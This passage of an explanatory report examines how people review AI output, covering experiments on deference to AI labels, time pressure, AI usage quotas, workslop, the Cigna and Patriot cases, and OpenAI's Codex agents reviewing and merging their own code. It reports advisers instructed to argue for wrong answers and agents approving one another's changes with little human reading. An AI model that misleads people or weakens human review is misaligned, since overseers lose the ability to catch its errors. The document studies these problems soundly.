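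*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and people who remain responsible for the risks. Wiles and colleagues also want firms to set review standards and make a person answerable for each agent, although their advice sounds like the opposite of Fuller's. They disagree mostly about whether a firm can manage an agent as carefully as an employee without staff coming to think of it as one. The experiment can't settle this because ALEX-3 was given a name, a supervisor and a place on the organisation chart all at once, and any one of them might have caused the harm.

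## Do people check less when told that a system is competent?

Telling people that a system is competent can raise their trust in it, but it doesn't reliably make them check less. In experiments, descriptions of AI have both increased and reduced reliance, depending on the kind of error, the task and what people experienced afterwards. The label "AI" made Greek teachers more willing to leave an unfairly low mark in place, but it made Danish physicians less willing to use a test result that was as informative as one they readily accepted.

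The ALEX-3 experiment varied whose work a draft appeared to be but gave participants no information about how good ALEX-3 was. Most of the experiments in this section varied something closer to a system's reputation, such as its type, stated accuracy or described competence. In all of them, researchers provided the description, not the participants' employer.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers also chose at random whether teachers read that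 the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.386 points under the colleague label and 1.586 under the AI label, a difference of 14%. After adjusting for things like the teachers' subject, county and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.302 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.5 points). Such adjustments usually change the result of a randomised experiment very little, so the true effect could well be nearer 14%.

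If every teacher had either left the 5 alone or corrected it to 8, the adjusted figures would mean that 46 in 100 left a colleague's harsh mark in place and 56 in 100 left the AI's. (Teachers could also choose marks in between, so these aren't actual counts.)

When the proposed mark was too generous, the average gap was about 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label. The difference is not significant, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.4, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks when they analysed all the teachers together. However, a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts the difference between them at only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. There is therefore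 better evidence that the AI label makes teachers less likely to correct harsh marks than that this effect is limited to harsh marks.

The direction of the error mattered more than the label. Under the colleague label, teachers' final marks were about half a point further from the fair mark when the proposed mark was too generous than when it was too harsh. Perhaps they disliked taking marks away from a student.

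The list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, so the label seems to have changed teachers' willingness to override a wrong mark rather than their ability to spot it. But no student's grade depended on the result, and the typical teacher spent about seven minutes on the whole survey. Teachers marking real work would have more reason to be careful, but they would also be more tired and wouldn't have a list of correct answers.

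The label's effect on harsh marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. A school might well choose some of these people to supervise an AI grader. The differences between the groups are uncertain, though, so they are a weak reason to choose someone else.

### Why defer to a grader they rated lower?

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the grader on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility. They rated the AI below the colleague whether the mark was harsh or generous, yet they were more likely to leave a harsh mark unchanged when it came from the AI. It is therefore hard to argue that they left the mark alone because they thought the AI was more competent. The same difficulty arises with the radiologists in Gaube's study, who relied on advice they had rated as poorer.

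Teachers may have taken harshness as a sign of competence, since the AI's disadvantage in rated ability was smaller when its mark was harsh. Another possibility is that they saw the AI as following fixed rules. Whether a mark was harsh or generous affected their opinion of the colleague but not of the AI. A teacher might suppose that a colleague who gave 5 instead of 8 was tired or in a bad mood, and correct the mark, but assume that the same 5 from an AI followed some rule.

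Goulas and colleagues looked for the cause with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For rated ability, the estimate is

indirect effect = a × b

Here, a is how much the AI label changes the ability rating, and b is how much the gap changes when that rating rises by one point. The researchers estimate that ability accounts for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect, or 73%, and that responsibility accounts for 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each rating separately and the ratings overlap.

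They explain the result by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability, which made teachers leave the harsh mark alone. But according to the ratings they report, the label lowered perceived ability, so a is negative. For a × b to be positive, b must also be negative. For example, if the label lowered the rating by one point, b would have to be −0.218. A negative b means that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected its harsh mark more, whereas the explanation requires them to correct it less. The explanation is consistent with the reported ratings only if the statistical adjustments reverse the difference in ratings.

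Even without this problem, the analysis couldn't establish the cause, because teachers rated the grader after they chose a mark. A teacher who left the 5 in place might have rated the grader highly to justify her decision. Haste could also have affected both her mark and her ratings. The researchers could randomly assign the labels but not teachers' opinions of the grader. They call the mediation results suggestive and propose experiments that directly change what teachers know about a grader's record.

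### The same accuracy in different words

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, varied what people read about an AI system's accuracy. They asked 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 images, all of the same kind. One group had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another had read that 80% were correct, and a third group had read nothing about its accuracy.

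On the images where the AI was wrong, students misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's errors. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that mentioning errors works better than saying nothing, but weak evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

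Telling students that the AI was 80% correct didn't make them less careful than telling them nothing, and if anything they made fewer errors. An accuracy figure may reassure people only if it is higher than they would have assumed. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier study by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI less when told its accuracy, whether as an 80% success rate or a 20% error rate.

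The students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. They had still followed its wrong advice most often, so a roughly correct belief about the AI's overall accuracy didn't protect them from its errors.

Physicians showed the opposite pattern in an experiment that changed the source of a test result but kept its stated accuracy the same. In Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), *AI adoption by human experts*, 372 Danish primary care physicians read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and estimated it again. Some were told the result came from a dipstick, a cheap urine test they used routinely, and others that it came from an AI tool that analysed the patient's medical history along with the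 dipstick result. Both groups were told that the test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one.

The dipstick result moved physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI result moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. About a third of the physicians (34.1%) largely ignored the AI, meaning they changed their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. Only 6.7% ignored the dipstick to the same extent.

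Because the accuracy figures were fixed, we can calculate how much the physicians should have changed their estimates. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%), so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it should cut the odds to a third. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the chance to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. Huang and colleagues' estimates imply that the average physician would lower it to about 23% after a negative dipstick but only to about 35% after a negative AI result. The gap would be much smaller after a positive result (68% against 65%).

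The physicians who did use the AI weighed its positive results as heavily as the dipstick's, but still gave its negative results too little weight. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training had taught them that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they had no such rule for the AI. This undertrust affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI.

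Physicians who ignored the AI tended to say that they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked. None of the physicians mentioned being held liable for its mistakes, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors. The experiment can't distinguish dislike of AI from caution about any unfamiliar tool, because the AI was hypothetical and the physicians had used the dipstick for years.

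This may also help explain why physicians resisted the AI label and teachers deferred to it. Teachers compared the AI with a colleague who might have made a careless mistake, while physicians compared it with a test they knew well. The tasks also differed, in that teachers did best by rejecting what they saw and physicians did best by using it.

### Descriptions that leave accuracy out

People may also rely on an AI system more or less after learning something about it that has little to do with its accuracy. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, with an AI suggesting the next few words. Three groups first saw charts of how much the AI supposedly valued things such as family, work and religion, and a fourth group did not. On average,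 the AI wrote about 20% less of the final text for the groups who saw the charts.

That average makes the result look more consistent than it was. Only one of the three groups that saw the AI's values differed significantly from the comparison group, which saw none. The AI wrote 24% of that group's text, about a third less than the comparison group's 36%. But that group answered a 15-question survey about their own values after writing, while the comparison group answered it before. The other two groups, which also took the survey first, showed smaller falls that could be chance. The analysis also appears to count each person's two texts as if two people had written them, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

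This study measured reliance as the AI's share of the text, not as whether people accepted the AI's errors. A person who writes more of an essay herself may make it more personal without making it more accurate. Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so if the charts changed how people wrote, it was probably by making them think of the AI as having a point of view.

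An AI's manner can make people more likely to follow its advice without giving them any new evidence about whether the advice is right. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) gave 462 working adults advice from an AI that always recommended the answer they hadn't chosen. The AI either sounded neutral or acknowledged their reasoning and called their first answer understandable. The understanding manner raised the odds of people giving up a right answer by about 51%, and of giving up a wrong one by about 80%.

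In Dorsch and Deroy's *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged three scenarios involving cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to their judgements. Both words are favourable, so this doesn't show that praise has no effect.

### How a large error undoes a favourable description

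Praise for an AI may stop influencing people once they learn it has made a serious mistake. Smith, Amo and Gonzalez (2025), in *Building Trust in AI*, had working adults read about workplaces where they relied on an AI for decisions, and described the AI either as highly competent or in neutral terms. The favourable description raised their trust and their stated willingness to act on the AI's output.

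The more than 300 participants also read that the AI had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports that people tended to forgive minor errors, especially when the AI had been described as competent. After a major error their trust fell sharply, and the favourable description no longer helped. The participants only imagined these situations and reported what they would do, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have checked the AI's work more closely.

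Losing trust after a major error isn't always reasonable. Suppose an employer accurately describes a system as 98% reliable, and one in ten of its errors is serious. In 1,000 outputs, the chance of at least one serious error is about 86%. Staff who abandon the system after such an error move from justified trust to undertrust, even though it is performing as described. The employer might avoid some of this reaction by also telling staff how often to expect serious errors.

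Participants in the Buffalo experiment were told about the errors, but reviewers often have to discover errors themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. In four experiments, people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with an adviser and could then change their answers. The researchers had instructed some AI advisers to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

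When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, so people had not learned which kind they were dealing with. An AI system could keep an undeserved reputation for a long time in work where nobody finds out which outputs were wrong.

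Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, 123 students had four conversations with an adviser and saw the correct answer after each. They then had a fifth conversation about a question they felt unsure of. Students whose adviser had been wrong all four times still sided with it 61% of the time. The instructions had warned them that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

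### A researcher's label and an employer's statement

Praise for an AI system may affect reviewers differently when it comes from their employer rather than a researcher. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on AI systems that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, and found few direct studies of how people check such systems in real settings. They also note that an organisation's branding may make it harder to judge how far to rely on a system, but that researchers have barely studied this.

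In the checking rule, a researcher's description of a system mainly changes p, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error. An employer's statement could also change how much of the loss from an error the reviewer expects to bear, and how large the downsides of checking seem. If a chief executive tells staff that a new system is highly accurate, an employee may conclude that nobody will blame her for trusting it and that her manager will consider long checks a waste of time.

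If a favourable description halves a reviewer's estimate of the error rate, a check is worth half as much to her. If the description comes from her employer and she also expects to bear only half the loss from a missed error, the check is worth a quarter as much. An experiment that measured only the change in her estimate would therefore underestimate the description's effect in the workplace.

But employees also have reasons to discount what their employer says. They may know that the firm has spent money on the system and wants it to succeed, and they can compare its claims with their own experience and their colleagues' complaints. Their attitudes to AI also differ, and in the emissions task these attitudes predicted how many errors people missed. Praise might reassure enthusiasts who already check too little, while sceptics might dismiss it as marketing.

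The researchers asked the Danish physicians to assume that the AI tool was clinically approved, but a third of them largely ignored it. More of them might have relied on it if it had really been approved and they had then spent months seeing colleagues use it and laboratory results confirm its predictions.

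## How do targets, workload and deadlines lead people to skip review?

If an organisation triples its output and keeps the same review hours, the time available for each item falls to a third, even if its policy requires careful review. Suppose a manager has six hours a week to review AI-assisted documents. She can spend 15 minutes on each if she receives 24, but only five if her team starts sending her 72.

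Suppose also that each document contains one error and that a 15-minute check has a 60% chance of finding it. With 24 documents, she catches about 14 errors a week and misses about 10. With 72, she could check 24 properly and approve the rest unread. She would still catch about 14 errors but would miss about 58, so tripling her output would increase missed errors sixfold. Spending five minutes on every document works slightly better. If each minute finds the same share of the remaining errors, a five-minute check finds 26% of them, and she misses about 53. For her to miss only about 10 again, the documents her team sends her would have to average about one error for every five or six documents.

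A full queue also effectively raises c in the checking rule, where c is the time and effort a check takes, because a minute spent on one document is taken from another. Some checks that used to be worth making no longer are, and the reviewer may skip them without trusting the AI system any more than before.

Most of the code reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said AI had increased the number of pull requests they received. Pull requests are proposed code changes that someone normally checks before merging them. About 61% of respondents said low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers were a problem, including 26% who called them a major one. These are reviewers' impressions, and the survey doesn't show how many more errors got through.

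### Working against a clock

Experiments on whether hurried people accept more wrong advice have had mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had online participants use a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, the researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without on-screen countdown timers.

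Among participants who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, those with timers agreed with its wrong or second-best choices 59% of the time, compared with 41% for those without. Each group had only about 46 people, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percentage points.

The timers also cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41, enough to complete about 29 puzzles in the 20-minute session instead of 16. Participants' average score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. On these averages, a hurried participant would earn nearly 80% more points in a session, so an employer who counted only points would probably favour the timers. But the participant would also accept about seven flawed recommendations instead of fewer than three.

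In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer. They accepted 51% of flawed recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be chance. However, people who had worked against a timer kept working fast after it was removed, so the experiment was partly comparing timed work with untimed work that was also hurried. If the same thing happens in offices, staff who learn to skim during a busy month may keep skimming afterwards.

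In the alien task, some people were consistently more careful than others, as participants who accepted more flawed recommendations in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second half. Anthropic's test of approval prompts couldn't show whether its testers differed in this way, with a few reading everything, or whether everyone read a little.

A time limit did not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers in an experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 485 people reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers and an AI chatbot that they could choose to consult. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions wrongly. Among people who consulted it, those with 30 seconds per question followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no limit.

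Time pressure still lowered accuracy. Across all the questions where the chatbot was available, people with a timer answered 38.9% correctly, compared with 51.9% for people without one. They also followed the chatbot's correct answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%). Some may have run out of time while typing a question or reading the reply, since the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong. Removing the deadline didn't make people careful, as those without a timer still accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers they saw.

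In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts had a 10-second countdown for half of their images. The countdown moved them further towards the AI's estimates. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. However, the countdown didn't make them give up correct judgements more often, and hurried experts with AI advice were still more accurate than unhurried experts without it, with average errors of 12.2 and 13.6 percentage points respectively. A laboratory that can't give its experts more time might reasonably give them the AI, although some of the AI's errors will get into their reports.

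Time pressure may also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure were less likely to adopt correct advice and less likely to keep their own correct answers. The effect on overall accuracy was small, at about three points.

The results may be mixed partly because the AI's answer was easier to get in some experiments than in others. In the alien task, the recommendation was already on the screen, so accepting it was the quickest way to finish. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants had to open a chat and ask, which used up some of their 30 seconds. An office reviewer with a finished budget in front of her is more like a participant in the alien task, because approving the budget is quicker than checking it for errors. However, the experiments used limits of seconds or minutes,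 and no participant had a week's worth of other work waiting.

People may drop good checking habits when time is short. Some participants interviewed for *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests, preferred to accept AI-generated code in small pieces they could review. Under time pressure, they accepted larger pieces and examined them less. They already knew what careful review required, so more instruction in checking would probably not have helped them much.

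### Targets for using AI

Many employers have also told staff to use AI more, which can create more work to review. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a November Washington Post report that some workplaces require employees to log a certain amount of time on AI tools or use a set number of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure usage.

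The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) describes several companies that pushed staff to use AI. In April 2025 the head of Shopify, an online shopping company, made regular AI use a basic expectation and part of performance reviews. Microsoft made AI use mandatory for its developers and a core measure in their appraisals. By February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture was linking senior staff's promotion prospects to their use of its AI tools. Shoosmiths, a law firm, offered its staff a shared £1 million bonus if together they sent a million prompts to Microsoft's AI assistant in a year.

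At £1 per prompt, a lawyer at Shoosmiths had little financial reason to send pointless prompts, but an employee whose appraisal depends on how much she uses AI has more. Both targets reward people for prompting an AI system, but not for spending ten minutes checking the answer, unless the employer also measures quality.

The best evidence on how staff respond to usage targets comes from a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. A teaching case from the HKU Centre for AI, Management and Organization (2026), apparently about the same company, reports that many employees stopped at exactly 200 queries and that use surged in the last days of each month.

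The company later halved the target to 100. Because its branches made the change at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't. The lower target reduced the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. Genuine work queries showed no clear change. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%, perhaps because they had been using selling time to meet the target.

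Gong and colleagues studied how staff gamed the target, not how well anyone reviewed the AI's answers. Pointless queries may do little direct harm to review, because unused answers don't need checking. It is a bigger problem when an employee meets her quota by generating reports that colleagues then rely on. Checking 200 answers a month for three minutes each would take her ten hours, and if her employer hasn't reduced her other work, she has to fit those hours in around it.

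Wilkins reports in *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use* that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Staff told the Financial Times that some colleagues were giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon replied that the tools helped thousands of employees automate repetitive work and that it was committed to using AI safely and responsibly. The Irish Times reports that the company then took the rankings offline and that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

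Other companies have started limiting AI use because of its cost. Business Today's *AI is changing how you work* reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Microsoft cut its internal spending on Anthropic's Claude by more than a third. A spending cap might reduce reviewers' workload by limiting AI output, but it could also lead employees to skip a second AI check on their work, because that check uses tokens too.

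This evidence doesn't show that mandates make review worse on balance. An employee who has to practise with an AI system may learn where it tends to go wrong and check those parts of its work more carefully. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford researcher quoted in the Washington Post report, argues that mandates can raise productivity at first but later leave staff feeling devalued, so they find ways to comply without thinking. The same could plausibly happen with review, but the medical-device company's data can't confirm it because they cover queries and sales.

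### Workslop and forced adoption

The closest evidence linking mandates to unchecked work comes from surveys about workslop, which is polished but empty AI-generated work. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, who coined the term, surveyed 1,150 American desk workers. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* reports that about four in ten said they encountered workslop at least once a month, and that each incident took almost two hours to deal with on average.

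The survey measured workslop by asking people whether they had received work that they thought fitted the description. Recipients can judge well whether a report was useful to them, but they are less able to tell whether an AI wrote it, and some may have blamed AI for a colleague's ordinary bad writing. They also couldn't report polished documents whose errors they never noticed, and these are more dangerous for human review than the ones they could report.

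The researchers estimated that workslop costs up to $186 a month per employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 41% of employees who encounter workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 would give more than $22 million a year. Both estimates depend on people's memory of how long they spent on each incident.

De Neve and colleagues also report that employees who felt forced to adopt AI had a 65% higher self-reported rate of producing workslop than those who felt encouraged. They don't give the underlying rates, so the absolute difference is unclear. For example, encouraged and forced employees could be producing workslop in 4% and 6.6% of their work, or in 20% and 33%.

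Employees who are required to use AI might also produce more workslop without being any more careless. Suppose an employee who is encouraged to use AI produces 20 pieces of AI-assisted work a month, and two of them, or 10%, are workslop. If a mandate leads her colleague to produce 33 pieces of the same quality, he sends out 3.3 pieces of workslop, or 65% more. His colleagues would have more bad work to deal with, but training him to check each piece better wouldn't address the main cause, which is the higher volume.

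Feeling forced differs from being subject to a mandate, since two people under the same policy may feel differently about it. De Neve and colleagues also found that employees who suspected AI was meant to replace them were more likely to feel forced. The same unhappy employees may therefore account for much of both this result and the earlier link between suspicion and workslop. An employer could learn more about a mandate's effect by introducing it in some randomly chosen teams before others and having outsiders rate the work without knowing which team produced it.

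### When relying on AI looks bad

Staff can also be under pressure to rely less on AI. For the field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into categories. Each worker chose a category, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to the AI's choice. A human resources specialist scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chance of being hired again at double the pay.

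As described earlier, workers followed the AI less when they knew the specialist would see how often they switched to its answer. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, or one to two more wrong images out of 50. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing when to switch, so they followed good advice less often. With a much less accurate AI, the same reluctance could have improved their results.

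Almog explains the loss with a simple rule. A worker should switch to the AI's answer when

q < r − k

Here q is how likely she thinks it is that her own answer is right, r is the AI's accuracy, and k is how much standing she expects to lose by switching to the AI's answer, measured in correct answers. If nobody can see her switch, k is zero, and she should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own answer.

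Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another, and they treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. This means that k, the penalty for a switch relative to a wrong answer, is a little over a third. A worker who expected to be judged this harshly would switch only if she was less than about 50% sure of her own answer. If she were 70% sure, she would keep her answer to protect her reputation, even though switching would make her 15 percentage points more likely to be right.

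The workers who rated one another had no good reason to be so harsh, because their bonuses depended on their partner's accuracy and not on how the partner achieved it. The specialist had also been told to judge expected accuracy, and the workers knew this. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong records didn't reduce the effect. People may worry even more in an ordinary office, where nobody tells them what an appraisal will reward.

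Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When they learned that the feedback would also reveal whether they used AI more than average, the share choosing confidence more than doubled.

This could encourage people to hide their use of AI. When Almog asked workers whether the feedback should reveal their reliance on AI, about 30% wanted it left out. According to the Irish Times, many office workers hid their use of ChatGPT after its launch in 2022 because they feared being accused of cheating. Almog also cites experiments in which people thought less of colleagues who used AI. In one, physicians rated such colleagues as having weaker clinical skills.

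Hidden AI use makes review harder for the next person. A manager who thinks an experienced colleague wrote a budget by hand may check the arithmetic and assume the colleague knows which licences are still active. If she knew an AI had drafted it, she might check whether any had been cancelled. If an employer counts prompts but its managers look down on AI use, staff have a reason to run trivial queries to raise their totals and to keep quiet about the AI's part in the work that matters. Nobody appears to have measured how many more errors get through when AI use is hidden.

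Making AI use visible could still help reviewers find errors, because they would know how a draft was produced. Almog's experiment wasn't designed to detect this benefit, since nobody reviewed the workers' final decisions about the images. Where work is reviewed, the benefit might outweigh the loss from staff using good advice too little. An employer could record AI use on each document for the reviewer and keep the record out of appraisals, although staff would have to trust the employer to do so.

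### Cigna's doctors and the Patriot crews

Two older cases show how an organisation can design a review that leaves reviewers almost no time to disagree. Both cases predate current AI systems. Investigators reconstructed them afterwards, so the evidence can't isolate the effect of workload or instructions as an experiment could.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were denying some claims in batches. A computer system first flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors then signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents.

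At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. Giving each claim even one minute would have taken 5,000 hours, so the doctors couldn't have reviewed the claims individually without far more time or more doctors, and how much they trusted the system made little difference. Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and a doctor's signature on a batch of denials makes it look as if the doctor has reviewed each claim.

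Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine tests, used simple sorting rather than AI, and didn't deny anyone care because the reviews happened after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. The 1.2-second figure doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, since a simple rule might be right about most of the claims it flagged.

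The US Army's Patriot crews had only about a minute to act. Patriot is an air-defence system that can identify targets and fire at them with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and then an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew believed they were under attack.

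A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defence system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for defending against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, so training operators to trust the software became much more dangerous. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

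The crews' trust was only one cause. British investigators found that the Tornado's identification signal hadn't worked and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the aircraft nearby. They also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. An operator who doubted the software would have had about a minute to set aside that training, with little independent information and what appeared to be a missile heading for her battery.

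## How do AI companies review work done by their own models?

AI companies also have more output than people can review carefully, because their own models now write most of their code. One team at OpenAI has stopped requiring anyone to read a change before it becomes part of the product. Anthropic says its engineers review Claude's work, but they now produce far more code than they could plausibly read. The evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, a staff survey and records of how people use Claude Code. None of it is experimental, so it shows more about what the companies do than about how many errors get through.

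### The path of a code change

Suppose an engineer wants an app to stop billing customers who have cancelled. She writes the change on a separate copy of the code, so it doesn't affect users yet. Automated tests run the altered program and check that it does what it should. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks what happens to refunds, and approves the change once the engineer has dealt with them. The engineer merges it, and the company later builds a release for customers from the main code. If customers report problems, engineers can reverse the change.

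An AI agent can take over any of these steps. If the agent writes the change but the colleague must still approve it, the pull request is a draft, and it waits when he is busy. If the agent may merge the change once the tests pass and a second agent approves it, the change is closer to an approved action, because it goes in unless somebody stops it.

The company can still have a tester try out the finished app before each release, but she sees how the app behaves, not which lines of code have changed. She would probably notice if the billing page crashed, but probably not if the app still charged the few customers who had cancelled on the last day of a month.

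Tests work as well on the 50th change as on the first, but they only catch errors their author thought to test for. If an agent writes both the change and its tests, it can make the same mistake in both. For example, it might wrongly assume that customers who cancel still owe a final month's fee, and its tests would then pass when the app charges them.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

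In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started building a software product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, would write everything, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the product had about a million lines of code, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used it. The team had grown from three engineers to seven and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

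These figures work out to about 670 lines per pull request and 2,300 lines per engineer per day, not counting lines that Codex later replaced. At 300 lines an hour, an engineer would need nearly eight hours a day to read her share.

Lopopolo writes that people may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, sends it to other agents for review, and revises it until they approve it. It often merges the change itself. The engineers decide what to build, turn users' feedback into criteria for an acceptable result, and check outcomes. When Codex keeps making the same mistake, they have it add a rule, a test or a document to prevent it. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, likens this to "relocating rigor", an idea from another programmer, Chad Fowler.

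Codex escalates work to a person only when the work needs human judgement. This saves a lot of time but allows errors of omission, since engineers may never look at a change that Codex wrongly treats as routine.

In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happens after merging. He looks at a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling, much as he would if he led 500 engineers. A person still decides when to prepare a release and must approve a quick trial of the app before it goes out. The "0% human review" in the interview's title refers only to reading code before merging. People also review complex plans and the definitions of how parts of the program connect before merging, according to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026).

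Reading a sample is a good way to find mistakes that recur. If Lopopolo reads 10 of 100 changes and 20 of the 100 contain the same fault, he has about a 90% chance of seeing it. If only one change has a fault, his chance of seeing it is 10%. A fault he misses can spread, because Codex copies patterns it finds in the existing code, including bad ones.

The team also had to adjust how its agents review each other. At first the agent writing the code accepted every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes went back and forth without being finished. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and to leave out minor problems, and it let the writing agent reject or postpone suggestions. This presumably sped up the work but let through some extra faults. Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults the reviewing agents catch. The team could measure this by planting errors,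 as researchers do when they test human reviewers.

Poor code built up faster than the engineers could clean it up by hand, even though they spent every Friday on it. Agents now search for it regularly and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) describes how a teammate replaced the component connecting Codex to the app while Lopopolo, who led the project, was using it. He didn't notice, and called the discovery "shocking". It shows that he no longer knew how some of the project worked, although nothing went wrong, and being able to swap a part without disturbing anyone is usually a sign of good design.

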